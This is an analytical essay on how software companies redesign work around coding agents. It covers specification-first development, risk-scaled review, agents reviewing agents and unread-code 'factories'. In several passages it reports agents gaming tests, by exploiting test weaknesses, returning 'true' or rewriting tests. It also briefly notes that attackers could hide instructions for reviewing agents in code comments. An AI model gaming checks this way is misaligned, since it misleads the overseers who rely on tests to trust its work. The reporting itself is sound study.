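The sample consists of volunteers working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. Sessions that a developer abandoned entirely left no record, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

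### Why agents have to guess

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 essay by a programmer with almost 15 years of experience, explains why agents so often need correcting. Its central concept is context, meaning everything a person or model can draw on while working. Experienced developers have a vast amount of context and usually recall the relevant part without searching for it. An agent has the text in front of it, which seldom indicates how important, recent or risky each item is.

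The essay's author doubts that developers could write down everything they know, because it would take millions of words and they would still leave out what they do not realise they know. An agent cannot work it all out from the code either, because the code does not record what people decided in a meeting. Developers usually tell an agent what a feature should do, but often forget to mention how fast it must be or which users with disabilities it must serve.

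The agent must therefore fill the gaps with assumptions. The author considers this a permanent trade-off, because an agent that asked about every uncertainty would never get anything done. Wrong guesses lead to isolated patches like those in Naur's compiler. Developers who accept them without much thought also lose their own theory of the program, so fewer people can correct the agent's later guesses.

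An agent can ease this trade-off by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a task leaves 20 points open, and the agent has a 99% chance of guessing right on each of 16 points and a 75% chance on each of the other four. If it guesses on everything, it gets the whole task right about 27% of the time. If it asks about the four doubtful points, that rises to 85%. This works only if the agent can tell which guesses are doubtful, and the author believes agents cannot do so reliably, even in principle. But they could benefit without doing it perfectly. Since developers intervene after half of their prompts, a few more questions might well save time.

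One commenter suggests that the argument would apply equally to human replacements. If eleven of a team's twelve engineers left, the company would hire new ones, who would also lack unwritten knowledge and make wrong assumptions, yet nobody would call their task impossible. The author replies that most companies would struggle badly after such a loss and might need two years to recover, and that automation is likewise very hard rather than impossible. The disagreement is then about how fast agents can learn compared with new employees. The author expects that even agents able to learn continuously could take months to learn what a capable engineer knows, and would need people's help.

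### Reading more, writing more and rewriting

The essay accepts that agents may one day process every past change, internal message and earlier agent session as well as the current code. All of that could come to tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The essay's guess is that 10 to 100 million well-chosen tokens might capture 95 to 99% of the context that matters most, and that models that can take in that much at once are probably at least two or three years away.

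An agent that can search does not need to hold everything at once. Today it could find the three failed attempts to tidy up the tax module in the project's history, if it knew to look, but it could find the payments team's plan only if someone had mentioned it in writing. Another commenter proposes training a model on a company's own code and records, but adds that general models have improved too quickly for such investments to pay off.

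Teams can also write more down, and those using agents already do. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Longer descriptions are useful only if they contain the reasons for a change. An agent drafting a description can list what it changed, but it cannot explain why a product manager wanted the change unless someone has told it. Writing a detailed specification before the agent starts is a more direct way to collect such reasons.

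Some old knowledge would become unnecessary if agents could rewrite programs quickly and at little expense. If they could rebuild the invoicing program overnight, nobody would need to know how to repair its fragile tax module. Naur observed that owners often find it cheaper to demolish a building than to alter it. But the new program would still have to suit the people who relied on the old one. A rebuilt payroll program with tidier tables could break the finance department's Friday copy, and the agents would have no evidence of that risk.

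### Gauges in the armouries

American gun makers faced a similar problem in the early nineteenth century. A filer shaped the parts of a musket's lock, its firing mechanism, by eye and touch until they worked together, so a part from one gun rarely fitted another. The government wanted parts that soldiers could exchange, and in 1813 it required them in a contract with the pistol maker Simeon North. Over the following decades, the national armouries at Springfield and Harpers Ferry introduced more and more gauges, metal templates for checking a part's shape and size. In 1827 inspectors reported that parts from John Hall's rifles, made at Harpers Ferry, were interchangeable. The armouries achieved the same for their standard musket only in the 1840s, about 30 years after North's contract.

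Filers kept finishing many parts by hand, but they now filed until the part fitted the gauge. The gauge replaced their judgement of when to stop, though they still needed much of their manual skill. Software tests can do the same for an agent, which edits the code until the tests pass. If the invoicing company had written a test for every wrong invoice the tax module ever produced, a newcomer could change the module more safely without knowing its history.

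Software tests differ from an armoury's gauges in several ways. An armoury spread the cost of a gauge over thousands of identical parts, while each new feature needs new tests, which are useful mainly for protecting it during later changes. An inspector could check nearly every dimension that affected a part's fit, but developers can test only a small fraction of the situations a program will meet. Code that passes every test can also be one of the patches Naur described.

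Agents can also pass a test without doing the work it was meant to check. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks on which agents exploited weaknesses in the tests in 13.8% of attempts. The musket's gauges remained valid for years because its design changed little. But some of the invoicing program's tests will be wrong when the payments team replaces the customer numbers next spring, and someone who knows about the plan will have to change them.

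## Software workflows designed around AI agents

At most companies, a developer who knows how many customers the company plans to have mainly uses that knowledge in code review, after an agent has written the code. Some teams have rearranged the work so that people contribute what they know before the agent starts, or so that nobody has to read the code.

### A test of redesign

One way to tell a redesign from a retrofit is to check which steps a company has removed, moved or reassigned. Writing code doesn't count, because every company that uses coding agents has handed over some of it. A step counts as reassigned only if the people who used to do it have stopped. If the invoicing company adds an AI reviewer but a developer still reads every change, it has only added a step to its process. Many of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied would probably fail this test, because people still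 did most of the reviewing after the firms adopted AI for it.

The table applies the test to four designs. A company can combine them, and it can pass the test and still be worse off.

| Design | Steps removed | Steps moved | Steps given to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification first | None | People settle details and approve tests before coding | Agents draft the tests |
| Checks scaled to risk | Human review of low-risk changes | The team rates the risk before review | Automated tests approve low-risk changes |
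| Agents reviewing agents | Human review of most changes | None | Agents review, and people settle disputes |
| Nobody reads the code | All human code review | People describe test situations before coding | Agents operate the program and judge the results |

The invoicing company's export feature, which lets customers download a year of invoices as one spreadsheet, shows how each design works.

### Specification first

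In specification-driven development, people approve a written specification before coding starts, and agents produce the code, tests and documentation from it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as a contract between people and agents, and contrasts this approach with "vibe coding", in which a developer chats with an agent and accepts whatever seems right. The resulting code may work, but the reasons for it are recorded only in a chat that teams rarely keep.

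For the export, the product manager and the developer first settle what the customers' request left open. They decide that "a year" refers to the invoice date, cancelled invoices appear with a mark, only the owner of a client firm can download the file, and the export must work for a client with 200,000 invoices. One agent turns these decisions into tests, the developer approves them, and another agent writes code until it passes. If the discussion took place in a long chat with an agent, somebody has to write down what was decided. *Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026) advises against letting an agent build from the chat itself, because it still contains assumptions that people later dropped.

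The bottleneck is now the time of the people who know the customers. An agent may finish the code in an hour, while the product manager needs two days to find out whether accountants want cancelled invoices in the file.

The design fails when the specification leaves something out. If nobody mentions that German spreadsheets use a decimal comma, the agent's code can meet the specification and pass every test while German customers get wrong amounts. The company can detect these failures by counting how often a complaint leads it to correct the specification as well as the code.

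There is little evidence on how well the design works. Díaz and colleagues relied mainly on practitioners' reports and call the evidence immature. Martin and Schwander surveyed students who had used such a process for a semester project in *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026), and 13 of 34 completed the survey. All 13 said that writing the specification first had made them sharpen the requirements. But specification was among the phases they most often cut short, and four found parts of the process unnecessary. One student said that a change agreed in one developer's session reached only that developer's agent, so the team's agents worked from different decisions.

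### Checks scaled to risk

The students complained most about the effort for small tasks. A company can avoid this by demanding less evidence for changes that can do little harm. Koch proposes four levels:

| Level | Typical work | Required evidence | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Prototypes, internal demonstrations | A quick trial | Optional |
| Routine | Documentation, small tidying-up | Targeted tests and automatic code checks | Ordinary review |
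| Production | New features, bug fixes, database changes | Wider tests, security checks, a plan for undoing the change | Mandatory approval |
| High assurance | Security, payments, medical software | Traceable requirements, independent tests, an audit record | Formal sign-off before release |

Koch has not tested this scheme. It is more cautious than one where people read only dangerous changes, because it keeps ordinary review for routine work.

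Under the bolder design, the invoicing company would split the export into two changes. Automated tests are enough for the new button and the column headings. A developer has to read the code that controls who may download the file, because a mistake there could show one client's invoices to another. For high-risk changes, Bhati suggests adding a canary release to the checks, in which a few users get the change first.

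The pace now depends on the few developers who can judge dangerous changes. The design fails when someone rates a dangerous change as safe, and the company usually discovers the mistake by tracing an incident to code nobody read. Suppose 1,000 changes a year skip human review and 1% of them are dangerous. A developer who reads a random 5% of the skipped changes will find, on average, one dangerous change every two years. Random checks can therefore reveal only a badly broken rating system. Having a person review every change to certain parts of the program, such as the access rules and the tax module, would be more efficient.

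Sending a change to a person also doesn't guarantee a careful reading. In 40 sessions with human participants, *TeamBench* (2026) found that people paired with agents often slipped into quick approval. A company could look for this by comparing the time reviewers spend on a dangerous change with the time needed to read it.

Another way to scale checks is to search every change for only the most serious faults. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, an article from AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents. Datadog's AI reviewer looks for faults that could cause an outage and ignores style.

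### Agents reviewing agents

The invoicing company could relieve its developers further by having agents review most changes and involving people only when the agents disagree. A reviewing agent might detect that the export would run out of memory with 200,000 invoices, and the coding agent could fix it within minutes. But both agents may treat January as the start of every client's financial year. Since they agree, no person would review the change, and clients whose financial year starts in April would get the wrong invoices.

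A second reviewer helps only if it finds faults that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share many blind spots because they learned from the same material, and that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) raises a similar concern that a model that has already written faulty code may then write tests that accept the fault.

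Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%. Part of the gain may have come from the other company's model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by it did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

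The quality of the reviewer clearly mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and each reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all tests.

| Model that wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
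|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13 that had worked. Letting Claude write the program without a review was the most economical choice. It solved about as many problems as having Codex write and Claude review, and cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. These models are no longer the newest, and a reviewing agent in a company could normally run the tests. But better models may still share blind spots. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate models' errors were more alike.

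The bottleneck in this design is finding a check that does not share the writer's assumptions. Tests can provide that check if something other than a model's opinion decides which ones to keep. Bhati describes a tool at Meta that generated tests and then checked whether each one ran, passed reliably and covered code that no existing test did. Only 25% of the generated tests increased coverage, but engineers accepted 73% of the tests the tool recommended.

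Shared blind spots are hard to notice because the agents approve changes quickly and seldom disagree, which makes the review records look excellent. The company could plant known faults, as Song did, and count how many the agents miss. *The End of Code Review*, which favours replacing human reviewers, acknowledges the danger and recommends using several reviewing agents based on different models and requiring all the agents to approve each change. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment.

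### Teams of agents

Companies can also divide the work of writing software among agents to try to finish sooner. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks from 12 public software projects. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program, and the features often required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other, and they succeeded only if the combined program passed the tests for both features.

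On average, pairs of agents were about 30% less successful than one agent that built both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents ignored direct questions, did not stick to the changes they had said they would make, and overwrote code they wrongly expected to merge cleanly.

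These results are now out of date. In May, CooperBench (2026) published new results on the project's website in which unstructured pairs succeeded in 51% of tasks, single agents in 56%, and teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and shared notes in 61%. Those teams took longer than a single agent, however, and the unstructured pairs saved only 24 seconds on tasks that took one agent just under four minutes.

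Rules seem to help most when software enforces them. *Relic* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose, adopt and revise rules for working together. On 47 CooperBench tasks with the same model, an unstructured pair of agents succeeded in 13, a single agent in 26 and a pair under enforced rules in 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, new agents passed 25.4% of checks when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text and 41.2% when software enforced the same rules.

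How agents are organized also affects the quality of their work. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents build ten web applications under ten arrangements. Changing the arrangement changed scores by more than 30 points out of 100 for the same task and model. Pipelines, in which each agent hands a finished piece to the next, did best overall, while heavy supervision by a managing agent lowered scores. But the best arrangement varied. When Claude Opus 4.8 built a messaging application, a team with a managing agent scored 94 and a pipeline scored 91, though the pipeline cost about a quarter as much.

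*TeamBench* found that teams of agents help when a single agent struggles and do harm when it already performs well. If single agents keep improving, fewer tasks may need a team. A company that assigns coding, testing and security to separate agents because its human staff have those jobs may be copying a structure that agents don't need.

### Nobody reads the code

In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, started a team that neither writes nor reviews code by hand. McCarthy (2026) calls this approach a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The software factories of the 1970s standardised programmers' work, whereas at StrongDM agents do the programming and people design the system the agents work in. Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, uses the term "dark factory" for software production in which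 nobody looks at the code.

McCarthy found that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true" or by rewriting the test. The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them where the coding agents cannot see them. It also built copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. A model then estimates the share of runs that would have satisfied the user.

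In one possible scenario for the export, an accountant in Munich downloads last year's invoices, opens them in a German spreadsheet and gets the same total as in the invoicing program. The company runs this scenario many times with different clients. If the accountant would be satisfied in 97% of runs, someone has to decide whether that is enough. That rate might be enough for the order of the columns, but not for the amounts.

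When agents write the code, the bottleneck is testing the program's behaviour. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that let agents write all its code. As output grew, people could not test the product fast enough, so the team enabled agents to start the application, click through it and record videos of it before and after they fixed a fault.

These workflows fail when a program passes its tests but doesn't serve its purpose. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. One of the researchers built it with agents and read almost none of the code. Users reported documents that passed the standard accessibility checks but had lost some of their meaning. The researcher responded to such failures by adding checks or changing the program's structure so that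 agents could not repeat the mistake. After 12 weeks, the tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product.

Poor structure is another risk, and it takes longer to show. Agents copy patterns they find in existing code, including bad ones. Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, cleaning up. It then wrote down its principles and had agents look for violations. A company that does not read its code could watch for changes that take agents longer than similar ones used to, or for fixes that keep breaking something else.

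### What the most advanced teams report

The table summarises the best-documented cases. Insiders or interested parties supplied most of the figures, and none of the teams compared itself with a similar team working without agents.

| Organisation | People | Period | Reported output | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, an internal product | 3 engineers, later 7 | 5 months | About 1 million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests | A member of OpenAI's staff |
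| StrongDM | 3 at the start | Nearly 7 months | No figures | Its chief technology officer |
| A Place for Mom, the Grace platform | Not stated | 10 months | 2,822 merged pull requests out of 3,478 | An article promoting a talk by its engineer |
| Davis and colleagues, the accessibility system | 1 engineer | 12 weeks | 420,000 lines of product code | The engineer and his co-authors |

OpenAI's team clearly redesigned its workflow around agents. It removed mandatory human review and most of the checks that can block a merge, and it gave review and much of the testing to agents. It also set strict rules for the program's structure at the start, which Lopopolo says companies usually postpone until they have hundreds of engineers. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. OpenAI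 sells the agent the team used, so it has an interest in a high estimate of the time saved.

Early progress was slower than the team expected because the agents lacked tools and clear structure. Measurements of the team's output in the first weeks would have shown the dip of a J-curve. The team still reported large gains within five months, but it consisted of three engineers building a new product, so they did not have to rearrange anyone else's work.

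A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, has used its Grace platform since November 2025. Agents review changes in ten stages. AAIF does not describe what people still check, so it is unclear how far the company has redesigned its process. StrongDM has removed more human steps than the others, but without figures its team's productivity is unknown. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $250,000 over a working year. The engineer in Davis and colleagues' study spent about $2,000 on Claude subscriptions in 12 weeks.

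The teams at OpenAI and A Place for Mom, and the team behind the accessibility system, all started with empty projects. They resemble the owners who adopted the new factory layout when they put up new buildings. We can learn little from their speed about how long a company with 20 years of old code would need.

### Why code volume is not output

Anthropic reports the most striking figures for a large company. Besides Claude's share of over 90% in September, the company's October 2026 securities filing reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

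The 90% share does not measure how much more Anthropic's engineers produce. If they used to write 100 lines a day and now write ten while Claude writes 90, the total has not changed. The share is also 90% if they still write 100 and Claude writes 900, but the total has risen tenfold. The share also depends on which code a company counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's leaders already put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

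The amount of code per engineer is also a poor measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

In a poll of 130 research staff, however, the median estimate was about four times as much output, only half the increase in code. Even that may be too high, because people judge their own speed badly. Díaz and colleagues note that developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. The rise from eight times to 45 times within a quarter suggests that the two figures measure different things or that the amount of code no longer reflects the amount of useful work.

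Much of the extra code is not part of the product. In the accessibility system, only about 27% of the lines belonged to the product, and OpenAI's million lines include tests, documentation and internal tools. OpenAI's agents also sometimes wrote their own version of a function that programmers would normally take from a public library, which adds lines but no features.

Agents can also be very active while producing little. *Relic* reports a team of agents that accepted 168 code changes from its members but merged only two pull requests into the main version. A team with enforced rules accepted 118 changes and merged 76 pull requests. Bhati proposes counting only "production-qualified" changes, which have passed review, testing and security checks, been released, and worked in use. This would be a better measure, though a company could still inflate it by splitting one feature into many changes.

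The 26% figure is closer to a measure of work, but it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also describes who leads the work rather than how much more work gets done.

### Who specifies, who answers and who learns

When agents write the code, the work of developers and product managers overlaps more. Lopopolo's engineers choose what to build, turn users' comments into conditions the product must meet, and check the results. In the accessibility project, one person set the goals, conditions and structure. He had 16 years of experience in software engineering and research, and a less experienced developer might not have recognised which failures called for a new rule. Davis and colleagues also expect faults to keep returning where engineers are allowed to ask for repairs but not to change the structure or the checks.

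An agent cannot be held responsible for a failure, so Díaz and colleagues suggest using the specification to decide who is. If the German amounts are wrong because the specification never mentioned decimal commas, the person who approved it is responsible. If the code departs from the specification, the person who released the code is responsible. This is harder to apply at StrongDM. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no person there reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copy of the service it ran against, while existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work. Customers will still hold the company responsible, so it needs to name a person who can stop a release.

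That person must also be able to find the fault. Austin Brown, an engineer at A Place for Mom, calls the gap between what a team ships and what it understands "comprehension debt." AAIF reports that an engineer there can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to repair it at 2 a.m.

Junior developers have traditionally learned by writing small features and having a colleague correct them. Agents now write many of those features. In Martin and Schwander's survey, 11 of 13 students described adopting code they did not fully understand, often because they were tired or short of time. Five thought they had learned less than they would have by programming everything themselves, and four disagreed. But 11 of the 12 who answered said the process had helped them understand software engineering concepts. These are students' impressions after one semester,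 and nobody tested what they could do without an agent. Companies could have juniors write test scenarios, investigate failures and build some features by hand, but that would take up time the agents were meant to save.

### What a bank or hospital supplier could use

Established banks and suppliers of hospital software could adopt specification-first development most easily, because they usually already have to document requirements and keep records for auditors. They would need to write more detailed requirements and have someone who knows how the bank branch or hospital ward works approve the tests.

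Companies could add checks scaled to risk, starting with the more cautious version that Koch proposes. For example, a hospital supplier would keep formal sign-off for software that calculates drug doses and relax the rules for an internal staff directory. This is safe only if the two are separate. If both are part of one old program and share a database, a change to the directory can break the dose calculation. The supplier would then have to split the program before relaxing any checks, which could take much longer than introducing the agents.

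Agents can review changes at these firms alongside human reviewers, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the code. They could replace human reviewers for low-risk changes once the firms have planted faults in code to measure how many the agents miss. AAIF reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has moved from AI assistants to agents with limited tasks in its own software development.

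Developing software without anyone reading the code is suitable for prototypes and for internal tools that cannot access patients' records or customers' money. For software that handles payments or drug doses, a firm would have to show that its test scenarios cover rare and dangerous situations, and the published accounts from OpenAI and StrongDM contain no such evidence. A bank could still use StrongDM's hidden scenarios and copied services to test code that its developers continue to read.

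## Years or decades: the arguments about speed

Some people expect established software companies to reorganise around agents within a few years, and others expect it to take decades. The case for decades draws on the history of earlier machines and has four premises:

1. When machines took over craft work in the past, the gains took decades to arrive.
2. The need to reorganise the surrounding work caused most of that delay.
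3. Software companies need a similar reorganisation to gain much from coding agents.
4. Companies cannot reorganise much faster now than they could then.

If all four premises hold, the supply of finished software will take decades to catch up with the supply of code. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be 41% confident of all four. Even if a premise fails, the change could be slow for other reasons, such as customers taking time to respond.

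### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known defence of a slow transition, the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but they expect its effects to spread slowly, as those of electricity did. Inventors discover how something works, companies turn it into products, and people then take a long time to adopt the products and adapt to them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, prepared for a paper and book project, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

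In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument fits the framework, because even a far better model has no effect on a company until people there use it.

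Critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts the technology in the same class as electricity. The objection is fair, because slow and fast transitions look alike in their early years. A share that starts at 1% and doubles every year takes more than three years to reach 10%, and then only three more to reach 80%.

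*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison for AI. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brains too. This objection is more about the size of the change than its speed, and a larger change could well take longer.

### What the history supports

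The historical premises of the case for decades are weaker than they first appear, because the Linotype, the spreadsheet and the FORTRAN compiler all spread within about ten years. People who expect decades can reply that these tools fitted into the existing workplace. But that reply narrows their first premise to the claim that gains took decades only where a tool did not fit.

Reorganisation caused only part of the delay. Factory owners spent much of the time waiting for cheap power and suitable machines, and AT&T converted small-town telephone exchanges last because machines saved little there. French cotton spinning is better evidence that reorganising takes time, since the gains came after the mills had mechanised, but most of the early mills closed instead of reorganising. The large American firms that bought computers are a better guide to companies that survive and reorganise, and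 their gains grew over five to seven years.

The other causes of delay may have modern counterparts. Electric power was expensive at first, and so is the heaviest use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher's bill would come to almost $6 million over a working year. Ordinary software work costs far less (the bill for the accessibility system was $2,000), so cost is unlikely to hold most companies back for long.

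### Whether a better agent would need a redesign

Agents may soon be good enough for companies to gain from them quickly without reorganising. An agent that could question the product manager, remember last year's mistakes and answer for its choices in a meeting could replace a developer within the existing procedures, as the Linotype replaced hand typesetting.

Besides its trials with developers, METR tracks how fast agents are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, horizons would reach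 a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the present pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

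Predicting horizons is difficult even a few months ahead. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although METR used a different set of tasks.

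An agent with a long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers may still be unable to fill a job. Companies can train models more easily when a computer can check the answer than when success is vague or slow to appear. METR therefore also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which feature an invoicing program needs next is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

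Agents also do worse in real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares agents' benchmark horizons, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, with horizons from data inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a broader index of model performance, so the ratios are rough.

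A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmark. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The growth rate in real work matters more to the dispute than the present gap, but there is little data on that rate so far.

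Agents' performance in OpenAI's data is also uneven. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. A job usually combines tasks of all these kinds. A company can't give the whole job to an agent that is good at one part and fails at another, so it has to redesign the job by dividing the work differently.

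Agents also learn little from doing a job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that models lack basic learning abilities and that this reduces how much they can do at work. He argues this even though he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030.

Even an agent that could fully replace a developer would not be enough, because the company would also need agents that could specify, review and release software. Once it had them all, gains could come quite suddenly, because people would no longer have to inspect the work between steps. The timing depends on whichever of these abilities agents acquire last, so the 3.6-month doubling time for software tasks indicates only the earliest this could happen.

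### Whether companies can reorganise faster now

A software company has no factory to write off. It can try a new procedure with one team and drop it within a week, while the other teams carry on as usual. Old code is the nearest equivalent to an old factory building, but agents can do much of the work of changing it, whereas motors did not help factory owners rebuild. Agents can write tests for fragile modules, separate the dangerous parts of a program from the rest, and turn old issue records into documentation.

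People still have to agree to the new arrangement and learn to work in it. Suppose a redesign takes 24 months, with 15 spent on technical work and nine on reaching agreement and practising. If agents do the technical work five times as fast, it takes three months and the whole redesign takes 12. Any further improvement in the agents can save at most those three months.

Companies also have to find out which arrangement works. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that in many companies staff say some of their work is faster, but the company's overall performance barely improves. It attributes this to companies not knowing where to use AI. Trials cost a software company much less than a mill owner, who had to put up a building to test a layout. But some results still take as long to appear. A team that stops reading the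 changes it rates low-risk may need a year of incidents to learn whether its ratings are correct.

When progress is rapid, new agents can also make a redesign obsolete before the company recovers the output it lost while reorganising. In the earlier J-curve example, a company that spent two years reorganising fell 42 units of output behind a retrofit, then gained 25 units a year on it. If new agents made its arrangement worthless after one year of gains, the company would end up 17 units behind. At METR's pace, horizons would double about 12 times in the 44 months the company needed to reorganise and catch up.

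A manager in that position may do better to wait, but the case for waiting is weaker if the reorganisation is quick. If agents cut it from two years to six months, and it still took a fifth of the company's effort, the company would fall only 10.5 units behind and catch up in about five months.

Some parts of a redesign also stay useful longer than others. Tests, specifications and records of past decisions are useful with almost any agent, but an elaborate division of labour among agents may become unnecessary as single agents keep improving. A careful company could therefore start with the tests and postpone the rest of the redesign.

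Companies that wait can copy what works elsewhere, as later French mill owners did, but if they all wait, there will be nothing to copy. Companies that move early take a different risk. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* warns that many companies are betting on agents improving faster than they create problems. If a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence slowed progress, these companies could be left with code their own staff no longer understood.

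### Customers and regulators

After a successful redesign, a company still depends on how fast its customers respond. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* argues that even companies run entirely by AI would get little immediate advantage from developing software 1,000 times as fast, because their main customers would still be people, who would react at the usual speed. It argues that a company with $20 million in yearly revenue would probably not increase that revenue at all by developing software five times as fast. The company would also have to make more decisions with the same amount of outside information, so its decisions might be worse.

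Suppose the invoicing company takes two weeks to build a feature and 12 weeks to find out whether customers like it. If agents built it instantly, the cycle would shrink from 14 weeks to 12, and the company could learn from about 17% more features a year. Data from the online stores that Demirer and colleagues studied are consistent with this example, since the number of new apps rose while people's total use of them did not.

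One good reply is that the company can test several features at once on different customers. Another is that it needs no new information from them for much of its work, such as repairing known faults, dealing with old requests or producing the same software with fewer people. Halving its costs would be a large gain in productivity even if no customer noticed a difference. The speed of customers therefore limits how fast companies can discover new products much more than it limits how fast they can save labour.

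Trials and approval further delay regulated and safety-critical software. Suppose a hospital supplier needs three months to build a new dose calculator and nine months to try it on the wards and get it approved. Instant coding would cut the total from 12 months to nine. To save more time, the supplier would have to persuade hospitals and regulators to accept a different kind of evidence. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to be slow to agree, because a mistake can kill a patient.

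Agents can run many more tests and keep better records, but they cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for six months. The argument also covers only part of the industry. Video games, online shops and a company's internal holiday calendar need no regulatory approval, so most other software could change quickly even if hospitals change slowly.

### New companies in place of old ones

An industry can also change without its old companies changing. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, though sceptical about large organisations, finds it plausible that new companies will outcompete many of them within a few years. A startup has no reviewers to retrain or old program to split, and from the first day it can require thorough tests and standard documentation and keep its discussions where agents can read them.

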